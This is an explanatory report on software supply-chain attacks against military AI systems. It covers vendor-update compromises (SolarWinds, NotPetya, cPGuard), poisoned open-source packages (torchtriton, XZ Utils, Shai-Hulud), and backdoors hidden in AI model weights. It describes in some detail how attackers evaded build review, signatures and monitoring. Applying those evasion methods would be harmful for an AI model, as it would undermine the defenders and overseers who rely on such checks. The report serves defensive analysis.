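# Software supply-chain attacks on military AI systems through vendor updates and inherited components

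## How trusted software carries an attack past the network perimeter

A software supply-chain attack reaches an organisation through software it chooses to install. The attacker alters a program or one of its components before it leaves its developers, and the target then installs the altered version as usual. Armed forces face this risk just as companies and ministries do, because they buy much of their software or assemble it from parts that other people wrote. A military AI system also includes a trained model, which often comes from outside too.

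### Breaking in and being installed

Most intrusions take place on the victim's own systems. *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces*, Alexandra Paulus's 2025 study for the German foreign-policy institute SWP, describes the usual pattern, in which an attacker sends a phishing email, gets into a company's systems and installs ransomware there. The company has some control over every step, since it can filter its email and monitor its network.

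In a supply-chain attack, the attacker breaks into a software vendor, takes over the server that distributes updates, and adds malicious code to the next update. The vendor's customers then install it because installing updates is good security practice. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists border routers and firewalls among the defences that this method bypasses. Firewalls are meant to block unwanted connections, but they let the update through because the customer wants it.

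CISA gives two reasons why organisations are so vulnerable to this kind of attack. The first is that many products run with high privileges. Antivirus, remote-access and IT-management tools need access to every machine, including the servers that control logins. Other products could work with fewer privileges but request the same ones at installation, and customers tend to accept the default. The second reason is that products regularly connect to the vendor's network to fetch updates. An attacker who controls that connection can use it to send malicious code, or withhold a patch so that a known vulnerability stays open. If the customer removes the intruders, they may be able to return through the same vendor.

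Every customer who installs the altered version of the software receives the malicious code. Attackers then pick the few victims they care about, as Russian intelligence did with customers of the US firm SolarWinds in 2019–20.

CISA judges that software supply-chain attacks usually take strong technical skill and long commitment, which points to state-backed groups, although criminals manage the simpler kinds. Paulus adds that a spy or saboteur may find it easier to bribe an insider, and that in open war it is often cheaper and faster to destroy an enemy position than to hack it. The supply chain suits an attacker who has time and whose target is hard to enter directly, such as a defence ministry in peacetime.

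### What the software is made of

A product's software supply chain is all the components, tools, people and services involved in making, delivering and maintaining it. Upstream means towards a component's makers, and downstream means towards its users.

Programmers usually build a product by adding their own code to ready-made components, many of them open source. A component that another component needs in order to work is called a dependency. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so a developer who installs one package inherits others without choosing them. These are called transitive dependencies. Developers download most packages from public package registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Each open-source package has at least one maintainer, who looks after the project and can publish new versions. Some projects depend on one person who maintains them as a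 hobby. Paulus points out that a vendor who uses an open-source package has no contract with its developers and usually does not know who they are.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much code is inherited through dependencies in 48 open-source projects that together could form a complete AI system, from data collection to the running model. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing those leads to 11,508 packages. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the inherited packages add about 309 million, or nearly four lines for each line of the projects' own code. A detector on a drone needs only a fraction of this software, so the ratio is more useful here than the totals. The ratio may be an underestimate, because the study did not trace transitive dependencies for C and C++ components.

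The build system is the set of machines and scripts that turn source code into the program the vendor delivers. An update is a later delivery of the same product that fixes a weakness or adds or changes a function. Before sending the program or an update, the vendor normally applies code signing, which attaches a cryptographic signature to the file. The customer's computer can use the signature to check which key signed the file and whether the file has changed since.

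A valid signature is useful evidence, but only about what happened to the file after signing. An attacker who is already in the build system can insert malicious code before the file is signed with the vendor's genuine key. Cesarano and Monperrus make this point about automated build pipelines, where the signature is valid because the legitimate system produced the file.

Unlike other software, AI systems include model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A developer can adapt published weights to a new task by training them further, which is called fine-tuning. A competent reader can, at least in principle, work out what a script or configuration file does by reading it, but Cesarano and Monperrus stress that nobody can do the same for weights by inspection alone. A backdoor, meaning a hidden function that serves the attacker and stays inactive in normal use,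 can sit in code or in weights, but it is much harder to find by inspection in weights. The input or condition that activates a backdoor is its trigger.

### Three routes, four kinds of risk

Paulus, who drew on more than 65 interviews and a workshop with international experts, describes three routes by which risk moves downstream:

- **Altered product.** Someone manipulates the software product itself, either in the version that the customer first installs or in a later update.
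- **Altered component.** Someone changes one of the pieces inside the product. The attacker needs no access to the vendor's systems, which makes this route harder still to detect.
- **Abused access.** Someone misuses the access that a service provider, such as a cloud host, has to the customer's software.

Paulus also sorts the risks by where they start. In a third-party attack, an outsider breaks into one link of the chain to harm someone further down. An insider attack comes from a person or company that already belongs to the chain. Paulus's insiders include disgruntled or blackmailed employees, suppliers that come under a hostile government's control, subcontractors' staff whose home state can compel them to disclose what they know, and strangers who take over open-source projects under false identities.

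The other two kinds, developer mistakes and lack of maintenance, do not require an enemy. A mistake can crash the customer's machines or leave a weakness that an attacker finds later. Repairs may stop because the customer has stopped paying, or because the vendor has gone bankrupt or cut off certain customers under sanctions. Sometimes a volunteer has lost interest in maintaining a component inside a product, and the vendor has not noticed.

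One list covers how the trouble travels and the other covers who or what began it, so most pairings are possible. For example, an insider can alter a component, and an outsider can abuse a contractor's login. Lack of maintenance fits this scheme badly because the harm comes from an update that never arrives, so nothing travels downstream.

Experts disagree about whether abusing another organisation's access to a victim counts as a supply-chain attack. CISA classifies it separately, as a "trusted relationship" attack. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, also separates the two in its catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018) covers tampering with products or their delivery before the customer receives them. It lists targets including development tools, source code, open-source dependencies and update channels. *Trusted Relationship*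 covers attackers who get in through an organisation that already has access to the victim.

The two cases are separated because the second doesn't require anyone to alter the product or any component. An attacker who logs in with a maintenance contractor's password can leave every file unchanged, so a signature check would find nothing wrong. Paulus concedes the technical difference but includes these cases in her definition because the resulting incidents are very similar and the same measures often help against both. Her wider definition is safer for a military planner, provided that nobody takes it to mean that checking files also protects against a stolen login.

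CISA's definition of a software supply-chain attack is also not quite consistent with the rest of its guide. It requires the attacker to infiltrate a vendor's network, but the guide lists malicious open-source code among the common techniques, and an attacker can plant that code without entering any vendor's network.

### What is different about armed forces

The risks described so far apply to a bank as much as to an army, but Paulus names four traits that make them worse for the army. The most obvious is the potential harm. Tampered software could control a weapon or expose a base, and because operations have to continue in a crisis, even an accidental fault in a logistics system can have grave results. Armed forces also rely on systems that belong to others, such as civilian infrastructure and allies' networks, so they do not know parts of their own supply chain.

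Militaries also depend on a few specialised suppliers. A force that has built its equipment around one company's proprietary technology has little leverage when it asks for better security, and often has no other supplier to turn to if maintenance ends. Procurement is also slow, and officials wrote the rules with weapons hardware in mind.

The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, puts the average time for a major weapon programme to deliver a capability at over 12 years, and rising. Platforms then stay in service for decades. The B-52 bomber is a 1950s-era design that the US Air Force plans to fly through the 2050s, with new engines, cockpit displays and radar. An aircraft in service that long will probably outlast many of the companies and volunteers whose code it contains, leaving more of that code unmaintained over time. GAO also found that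 the B-52 engine programme plans to run two key cybersecurity tests after production starts, although the Pentagon guidance in force at the time recommended running them during development, when repairs are easier.

At the same time, armed forces want to change their software much faster. Under "software-defined defence", a military changes what its equipment can do by sending an update instead of modifying the hardware. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, 2026) describes weapon systems that engineers can reprogram in hours, days or weeks, and gives the example of the US Navy updating the Aegis combat software on a warship at sea in 2024. It warns that the Pentagon can now field such changes faster than it can test them, and cites a 2024 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which found the gap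 between fielding and testing widening. The study is useful support because two of the paper's three authors used to run the Pentagon's office for operational testing and might be expected to want more of it.

Paulus thinks most armed forces are still a long way from software-defined defence, and many large platforms have few connections to other networks, which gives them some protection for now. GAO found only three programmes in its review using the Pentagon's special purchasing route for software, although the Secretary of Defense had made it the preferred route in March 2025.

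Slow purchasing makes it hard to replace a supplier who turns out to be careless or compromised, and fast updating adds to the risk because more new code arrives from that supplier, with less time to examine each delivery. Of 19 fast-track programmes that GAO reviewed, only four had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another purchasing route.

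### An invented example: the drone-video detector

In a hypothetical example, a defence vendor supplies detection software that runs on a reconnaissance drone and marks possible military vehicles in its video for a human operator. The software consists of an operating-system image, several hundred Python packages, an openly published vision model that the vendor has fine-tuned on military imagery, and a runtime (the program that executes the model on the drone's chip). The vendor sends an update every month.

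The conditions for such an attack are realistic. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that most of the algorithms that guide Ukrainian drones on their final approach are based on free open-source models, which the Ukrainians retrain on classified battle data. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) names YOLOv8, an open-source object detector, among the programs in use. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a discussion at a Washington think tank, the analyst Kateryna Bondar describes modules with a chip, and sometimes a camera, that attach to a drone and analyse the video on board. All three accounts rely on Bondar, so they should be counted as a single, well-placed source. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* adds that developers can quickly update and retrain the software on these small, cheap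 chips.

| Part of the invented detector | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Operating-system image | The image's publisher; the maintainers of the software inside it; the vendor's engineers who adapt it |
| Several hundred Python packages | The maintainers of each package; anyone who steals a maintainer's login; the operators of the registry |
| Openly published vision model | Its original developers; anyone who controls their account on the public site that hosts the weights |
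| Fine-tuning on military imagery | The vendor's training team; the people who collect and label the images; the maintainers of the training software |
| Runtime on the drone | The runtime's maintainers; the chip maker, through its drivers; the engineers who convert the model for the chip |
| Monthly vendor update | The vendor's developers; the administrators of its build system and update server; the holders of its signing key; contractors with access to any of these |

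Some of these people have more influence than their place in the table suggests. Cesarano and Monperrus note that developers often use one base image for both training and running a model, so a single change to the image affects both. Such an image may itself be a stack of several older images, with no single list of everything inside. The runtime also matters because it can change a model's answers. Engineers often store a model's weights at lower precision to fit it onto a small chip, and the converted model keeps the same name but gives slightly different answers. A new driver can also shift the answers without changing the weights.

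An attacker could reach this detector by any of Paulus's routes. An intruder in the vendor's build system would alter the product, a hostile maintainer of one Python package would alter a component, and someone with a contractor's stolen login would abuse access. The armed force can accept, delay or refuse the monthly update, but its only contract is with the vendor. The vendor has no contract with most of the people in the right-hand column, yet its signature covers the whole bundle, including the packages and the original model that its staff did not write.

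## Attacks through vendor updates

An attacker who wants to exploit a vendor's update must alter it somewhere between the programmer's computer and the customer's. Where the attacker does this determines what they gain and who might notice. The monthly update to the hypothetical drone detector would pass through the same six steps as most commercial updates.

### The path of an update

A vendor's programmers write an update as source code and keep it in a repository, which records every change and who made it. An attacker with a programmer's login can add a backdoor to the code, and every later release will contain it. The attacker risks discovery, because other programmers read the same code and can see the change in the repository's history. Customers usually can't see the code or its history, because most vendors keep their source code private.

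Next, the build system turns the code into a program. An attacker at this step can change the finished program without touching the repository, so programmers who review the source find nothing wrong. A customer could catch the change by rebuilding the program from the same source and comparing the results. That requires access to the source and a build process that gives identical output every time, known as a reproducible build.

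The vendor then signs the program. Its computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs the hash with a private key that only the vendor should hold. An attacker who altered the program during the build doesn't need to do anything at this step, because the vendor signs the altered version. An attacker who steals the key gains much more, because they can sign any file. The customer has little evidence of an attack at this point, perhaps only a version number that the vendor never announced.

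A distribution server holds the signed file for customers to download. An attacker who controls only this server can replace the file, but the replacement will fail a signature check because the attacker doesn't have the signing key. The attacker can still withhold a patch or offer an old version that has a valid signature and a known vulnerability. Some update frameworks are designed to prevent both attacks. The attacker can also send one customer a different file from the one others receive, which that customer would have to compare hashes with other customers to detect.

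The customer's machine should then check the signature by recalculating the hash and using the vendor's public key to confirm that the signature matches. A failed check is the only automatic warning the customer gets in the process. Some updaters skip the check or only confirm that they have reached the right server, so an attacker needs to compromise only the distribution server.

Finally, the machine installs the update. The updater usually runs with administrator rights because it has to replace program files, and the attacker's code inherits those rights. After that, the customer can notice only odd behaviour, such as an unfamiliar connection or a program that reads files it has no reason to open. Office networks often have software that looks for such signs, but a small computer on a drone probably has none, and its operator might see only that the detector had started to miss vehicles.

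### SolarWinds: a backdoor added during the build

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages the equipment on large networks. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), intruders were in the company's network as early as January 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds had earlier said that they entered its development environment on 4 September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021). Both dates can be right if the intruders spent months in the ordinary company network before reaching the machines that build Orion. They inserted test code first and began adding the backdoor in February 2020.

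Investigators know how the attackers inserted the backdoor into SolarWinds' Orion software because they found the attackers' tool on a build server. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes the tool in *SUNSPOT*. Every second, the tool checked whether the server was running Microsoft's standard build program. When that program started to build Orion, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished.

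The attackers designed much of the tool to prevent build errors, which SolarWinds' programmers would have investigated. Before each swap, the tool checked the original file's hash to avoid overwriting a version the attackers had not prepared for. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings that their code might have caused. They included a way to stop the tool safely, because killing it halfway through a swap could have broken the build.

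SolarWinds later confirmed that the attackers had worked only in the automated build environment and had not modified its source code repository. A government customer with a contractual right to inspect Orion's source code would therefore have missed the backdoor unless it had rebuilt the program and compared the result with the version SolarWinds shipped.

SolarWinds then signed the altered component in the normal way. The first public report on the attack, FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), dates the signature to 24 March 2020. The attackers had changed the component before SolarWinds signed it, so the signature was valid and they did not need to steal the key or forge a signature.

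Customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June 2020. According to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, they logged in to the company's site with a password and waited for the update to reach their servers.

After installation, the backdoor stayed inactive for a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days. According to GAO, the delay was meant to avoid detection. An administrator who tested the update on a spare machine for a week before installing it everywhere would have seen no malicious activity. The backdoor then looked for security programs, disabled some of them, and stayed inactive while certain others were running. FireEye found that the backdoor's traffic imitated Orion's own usage reports and that it stored the information it gathered in Orion's legitimate configuration files. A customer monitoring the network would have seen what looked like Orion's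 routine communication with its maker.

A security firm found the first evidence of the campaign in November 2020, about eight months after SolarWinds had signed the altered file.

### Why the attackers pursued so few customers

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update and that the attackers compromised fewer than 100 of them. The company had an interest in reporting a low number of victims. An official cited by GAO said nine of the victims were US federal agencies. GAO warned that the intruders might still have hidden access to some networks.

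The attackers had built the selection into the backdoor. When it first contacted them, it sent an encoded form of the victim's network name so they could identify the victim. Depending on the response, the backdoor either connected to a control server for further commands or shut itself off permanently.

A spy service that spreads a backdoor through a vendor update has good reasons to use it on only a few targets. To reach ten agencies through an update, it has to infect thousands of other organisations as well. Each machine on which the attackers use the backdoor adds to the risk that someone will notice, and one discovery is enough to expose it everywhere else.

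The attackers' later conduct fits this explanation. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) found that the attackers had separated the Orion backdoor from their later tools as far as they could. A defender who found one of those tools would therefore have had trouble tracing it to Orion. FireEye adds that the attackers removed their backdoors once they had working logins, and often used separate servers for each victim.

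Attackers are probably also limited by labour, since people have to explore each network and decide what to steal. Most of the 18,000 customers would not have been worth that effort, but a defence ministry would be, so being one customer among thousands does little to protect it.

### What the attackers reached at the Pentagon and the nuclear agency

The US Defense Department had 1,500 installations of Orion, 560 of which contained the backdoor. David McKeown, the department's senior information security officer, gave senators these numbers in April 2021, as reported in Nextgov's *Pentagon Not Compromised by SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange Hacks, Official Says* (2021). He said the department had searched its sensor data, sent teams to examine a few installations more closely, and found no sign of compromise. The New York Times had earlier named the Pentagon among the agencies the hackers infiltrated.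 Both accounts can be true, because McKeown did not count an unused backdoor as a compromise.

His written testimony, *Future Cybersecurity Architectures* (McKeown, Joyce and Chase, 2021), was more cautious. It also stated that the defence network was not compromised, but added that the altered software had greatly increased the risk of intruders moving between systems or gaining higher privileges within the network.

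McKeown's finding carries some weight because the department knew where its Orion installations were and searched for signs of intrusion. But it rests on an absence of traces, and these attackers were unusually good at removing them. GAO also found that federal agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

It remains unclear why Russian spies would leave 560 backdoors into the US military unused. They may have judged the risk of discovery too high, or the department's network may have blocked the backdoors' outgoing connections. The other 940 installations probably lacked the backdoor because they had not received one of the affected versions. If so, some of them were safe because they had been updated late.

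General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said that his command had isolated every Orion installation and disconnected it from defence networks. The department therefore lost, at least for a time, a tool it used to manage those networks. A second general confirmed in AFCEA's *DISA and JFHQ-DODIN's Orchestrated Response to SolarWinds* that the department had spent resources on the problem despite finding no compromise. Both accounts come from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

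McKeown and his co-authors wanted to speed up the move to "zero trust", under which the department keeps checking whether software may use each system, even after approving the software. This would confine a tampered program that has a narrow function. It would probably help less with Orion, which had to communicate with equipment all over the network.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, also received the malware. A spokesperson for its parent, the Department of Energy, confirmed in The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack* that the attack had affected the agency's business networks. Five days after FireEye's disclosure, while its investigation was still under way, the department stated in *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that the malware was on business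 networks only and had not affected essential national security functions.

Paulus goes further, writing that the update let Russian spies collect data at the agency. In its statement, the department neither confirmed nor denied a theft. The statement does establish that hostile code got into the offices of an agency with very strict security. There is no public evidence that the code reached any weapons system, but business networks matter too because they usually hold emails, contracts and staff records.

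GAO concluded that the attackers' main purpose was espionage, but that the same access would have let them carry out far more destructive operations.

### NotPetya: an update used for destruction

Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had already used a vendor's updates to carry out a destructive attack in June 2017. It broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes, and added a backdoor to several updates that spring. On 27 June, the day before a Ukrainian national holiday, it used the backdoor to release the NotPetya malware.

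NotPetya encrypted the victim's files and demanded a ransom, but paying could not recover them. The identification code on the victim's screen was random, so the attackers could not have used it to work out a decryption key. The malware also spread by itself between machines, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows, so one computer with M.E.Doc in a Ukrainian branch office could disable a multinational company's network. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and the White House estimated the total damage at around $10 billion. The US and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018.

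The attackers could have been as selective as the SolarWinds group. The security firm ESET found that the M.E.Doc backdoor collected each company's official registration number, which identified the victim exactly. Instead, they hit everyone they could reach, and companies outside Ukraine suffered much of the damage.

The attackers behaved differently because their aims differed. A spy has to protect the backdoor to keep quiet access for months, while a saboteur gives it up on the day of the attack and has no reason to spare the less important victims. The Pentagon had time to count and search its Orion installations, whereas NotPetya's victims had perhaps minutes and mostly had to rely on backups and on barriers between their networks. Paulus also counts the 2022 attack on the satellite operator Viasat, which disrupted Ukrainian military communications, as sabotage through a hijacked update.

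### DAEMON Tools and what a signature proves

Attackers still use this route. In May 2026 the Russian security firm Kaspersky found a backdoor in the official installers of DAEMON Tools, a Windows program that opens disk images. The installers came from the developer's website and carried the developer's genuine digital signature. According to Kaspersky (2026), the attackers had been distributing altered versions undetected for about a month, since 8 April.

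The attack followed the same pattern as SolarWinds on a smaller scale. Kaspersky recorded several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries, and about a tenth of the affected machines belonged to businesses and other organisations. On most of the machines, the attackers tried to install a small program to list the software and running processes. They sent a second backdoor to only about a dozen machines, at government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations in Russia, Belarus and Thailand. Some of the commands for this second stage failed because of typing errors, which Kaspersky took as a sign that a person was entering them by hand. This supports the idea that labour limits the number of victims.

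Kaspersky's figures cover only machines that run its products. The US government banned the sale of those products in 2024, so the figures would include few American victims. The firm found Chinese text in the malware but did not attribute the attack to any group. It also could not tell whether the attackers wanted intelligence or money.

A public vulnerability record, GCVE (2026), states that the attackers had reached the developer's "build or distribution infrastructure". The altered program had a valid signature, so the attackers must have changed it before the developer signed it or been able to use the signing key themselves. Control of the download site alone would not have been enough, because any change to a signed file breaks its signature.

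A valid signature therefore protects customers against tampering on a download server or in transit, but it does not prove that the program matches its source code or that anyone at the vendor looked at the contents before signing. In the drone example, the army could not tell from a valid signature on the monthly update whether the model inside was sound.

After it was attacked, SolarWinds revoked its old certificate, issued a replacement, and added checks on the finished program after each build, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. But a vendor can only revoke a certificate once someone has discovered the attack, and a machine that rarely goes online may not receive the revocation for a long time.

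DAEMON Tools was one of several such cases in 2026. Earlier that year, Kaspersky had investigated supply-chain attacks involving the antivirus product eScan, the text editor Notepad++ and the hardware-information tool CPU-Z. These are not military programs, but a defence vendor's engineers could easily have them on their workstations. An attacker could then use an infected workstation to try to reach the vendor's build system.

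### cPGuard: from first probe to fake update in ten hours

The SolarWinds attackers prepared for more than a year. In November 2026, someone attacked the customers of cPGuard, a security product for web-hosting servers, after about ten hours of preparation. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) is based mainly on notices from the vendor, OPSShield.

The attacker began on 1 November by registering as a customer under a false name and installing a free trial, which showed how the product communicated with the vendor. About an hour and a half later they sent crafted requests to the vendor's billing portal, and within minutes they could run commands on the server behind it. They took the contact details and hashed passwords of about 7,900 customers. Early on 2 November they spent five minutes uploading fake updates to the vendor's storage.

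Over about the next 70 minutes, about 2,950 customer servers installed the fake update and ran it as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine. The update was a short script that collected password hashes, login keys and cloud-storage keys, and left a hidden way back in. In an early notice, OPSShield said the script sent the stolen data to the company's own licensing server, where the attacker could retrieve it later. If so, a customer's firewall would have recorded only a connection to a familiar vendor.

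The attacker had obtained the access key for the update storage, so they apparently did not need to touch the build system. The fake files passed whatever checks the customers' servers made. OPSShield does not yet know how the attacker got the key.

OPSShield attributes the speed of the attack to AI tools, which it says let attackers find weak points and write custom programs in hours instead of weeks. This is plausible, but the company has not shown that this attacker used AI, and it does not know how the attacker gained control of the billing server. A practised human team that already knew of a flaw in the portal might have been just as fast.

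The SolarWinds attackers hid for months, but this attack needed little more than an hour. CISA's 2021 judgement that such attacks usually take strong skill and long commitment therefore looks less reliable for small vendors, which may well be among an armed force's suppliers.

### CrowdStrike: the reach of a single release

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, the firm that had analysed the SolarWinds tool, sent a faulty update to its security product, Falcon. No attacker was involved, but according to Paulus the update temporarily disabled about 8.5 million devices worldwide.

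The update was a small data file that told Falcon what suspicious behaviour to look for. It made the program try to read a 21st input value when there were only 20. Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

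A signature check could not have helped, because the file came from the vendor. Some customers had set Falcon to stay a version or two behind the latest release, but their machines crashed too, because the setting applied only to new versions of the program and not to these data files. A customer who wants to test updates before use therefore needs to know every channel that can change the product. For the drone detector, that would include new model weights or settings that the vendor sends separately from the monthly update.

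The incident also gives an idea of what an attacker could do with a large vendor's update system. The cPGuard attacker reached fewer than 3,000 servers in about the same time, largely because cPGuard has far fewer customers. An attacker who controlled a channel like Falcon's could have run code with the highest privileges on millions of machines before anyone withdrew the file.

The Pentagon said the CrowdStrike outage had not affected its operations. This does not show that military networks would withstand a bad release from a vendor they depend on more heavily.

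## Attacks through inherited code

An attacker who alters one of the several hundred Python packages in the hypothetical drone detector doesn't need access to the vendor's build system, because the vendor will download the altered package and sign it along with the rest of the monthly update.

### How one package brings in many

A developer who wants a package adds its name to a list, and a program called a package manager downloads it from the registry. The package has its own list, so the package manager also downloads the packages on it, then the packages those need, and so on.

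In these lists, developers usually specify a range of versions, such as any release in the 0.3 series, because later releases in a series are supposed to fix faults without changing how the package works. The package manager selects the newest release in that range. A release published in the morning can therefore be in a product by the afternoon, even though nobody at the vendor has read it or decided to adopt it.

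Many projects limit this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including the transitive dependencies. The package manager then installs only those versions. But developers have to update the lockfile eventually, or the product will miss security fixes. One command can change dozens of versions, and a reviewer sees little more than new version numbers and hashes.

### The chance that at least one package is bad

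Let p be the chance that an attacker compromises a given package within a year, and n the number of packages in a product. If compromises are independent, the chance that every package stays clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance per package (p) | 500 packages | 2,000 packages | 11,508 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.5% | 2% | 11% |
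| 0.0001 | 5% | 18% | 68% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 86% | over 99.9% |

All three values of p are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on which is closest to the truth. The last column uses the total that Cesarano and Monperrus found for their 48 AI projects. If p is 0.0001, a vendor that examined any one package would almost always find it clean, but with 2,000 packages it should still expect a compromised one about every five years.

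The assumption of independence is wrong, because one person often maintains several packages. Suppose 100 people maintain five packages each, and anyone who steals a maintainer's login alters all five. If p is now the yearly chance that a given login is stolen, the yearly chance of any compromise falls from 5% to 1%, but each compromise affects five packages. A campaign that spreads from one maintainer's account to the next makes compromises even more correlated, and raises p for all the packages while it lasts.

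The formula also counts compromises that never reach the vendor. A bad release may be online for only an hour, and it can harm the vendor only if the vendor fetches it in that time. The risk to a single vendor is therefore lower than the figure in the table, by an amount that depends on how often the vendor fetches new versions.

### Getting a bad package installed

The quickest method is to steal a maintainer's login and publish a new version of a package that people already use. An attacker without a login can register a package name that looks like a well-known one and wait for a developer to type it by mistake or an AI coding tool to suggest it. Attackers can also exploit the way package managers choose between public and private sources, or join a project and do useful work until its maintainer trusts them with releases.

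In December 2022, PyTorch, a framework that many developers use to train and run AI models, was affected by a clash between a private and a public package name. Its "nightly" version, published daily for people who want the newest features, needed a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. Someone registered the same name on PyPI, the public Python package index. PyTorch later explained that the package manager gave PyPI precedence, so it installed the stranger's package instead of the real one.

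The false torchtriton collected the machine's name, its settings and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, including the keys for logging in to other machines. It sent this data disguised as requests for internet addresses, which many firewalls allow. It ran only when a program loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default.

Linux users who installed the nightly version of PyTorch between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package, but users of the stable version did not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reports over 2,300 downloads. According to the cloud-security company Wiz (2022), the uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Nobody can verify the deletion, and a researcher would not have needed to take people's keys to demonstrate the vulnerability.

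PyTorch renamed its package to pytorch-triton and registered a harmless placeholder under that name on PyPI to prevent a repeat. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious package and hand over the old name. An attacker who learns the names of a defence vendor's private packages can attack the vendor in the same way if its package manager also checks a public registry.

### XZ Utils: more than two years of useful work

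XZ Utils is a set of tools and a library for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. According to an analysis cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it. One man, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for more than a decade as an unpaid hobby.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), compiled by the programmer Russ Cox, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a harmless patch on 29 October 2021, then sent more, also harmless. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Collin, the maintainer, was slow to accept them, and in May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained another version of the software. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that the project was a hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand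 part of the project to someone else.

By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. The complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so the attacker probably invented both people to pressure Collin.

Tan was adding code directly by December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. The Intercept (2024) noted that Tan, as co-maintainer, no longer needed approval for changes. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's recorded changes and mailing-list messages and found that Tan did most of the maintenance in 2023, including work on translations, automated tests and the build system. Much of this work was genuine and necessary, but it also gave Tan control over the parts of the project that the attack would need.

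Tan introduced the backdoor in two parts in February 2024. On the 23rd, Tan added compiled code to the repository, disguised as sample files for testing the library. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0, whose release archive contained a script, missing from the repository, that built this code into the library. Such archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so the script would not have looked odd. As with Orion, a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed the step that made the attack work.

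Tan's target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ Utils, so a list of its dependencies would not have included it. But Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services, and systemd's library loaded XZ's library. A person with the attacker's private key could have run any command on an affected server without logging in.

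Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft who described himself as "*not* a security researcher", found the xz backdoor because logins had become slow. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes a failed login that took 0.8 seconds on an affected machine instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected Debian's copy of the package, then traced the problem to the xz project itself. He alerted Debian and a private list for Linux distributors on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day.

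The backdoored versions had been available for 33 days. Few distributions had adopted them, and most of those had done so only in pre-release versions such as the Fedora 40 beta. Przymus and Durieux think Tan was aiming for Red Hat 9.4, due at the end of April, which would have put the backdoor on the servers of many companies and governments.

Chance played a large part in the discovery. On 29 February another developer proposed a change that would have cut the link between systemd and XZ Utils, for reasons unrelated to security. Tan may have rushed to get the backdoor into the distributions before the change took effect, and that haste may have caused the memory errors that Freund noticed. With another month of careful testing, Tan might well have removed them.

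Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Jia Tan worked unpaid for more than two years before getting anything in return, which suggests a state employer, but there is no direct evidence of one.

### Shai-Hulud: stolen logins that steal more logins

In September 2025 an attacker automated the theft of maintainers' accounts with Shai-Hulud, malware that spread through npm by itself. According to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), the malware searched an infected developer's machine for passwords and keys, especially those for GitHub and the large cloud providers. It sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public repository. Then it logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published new versions. Those versions infected the machines of other developers who installed them.

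The npm compromise reached over 500 packages. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) recorded that the security firm Socket disclosed the campaign on 15 September and that the affected packages included some published by CrowdStrike. CISA told organisations to return to known safe releases from before 16 September and to replace all developer credentials immediately. Replacing credentials is the more laborious step, but removing a compromised package does not stop attackers from using keys they have already stolen.

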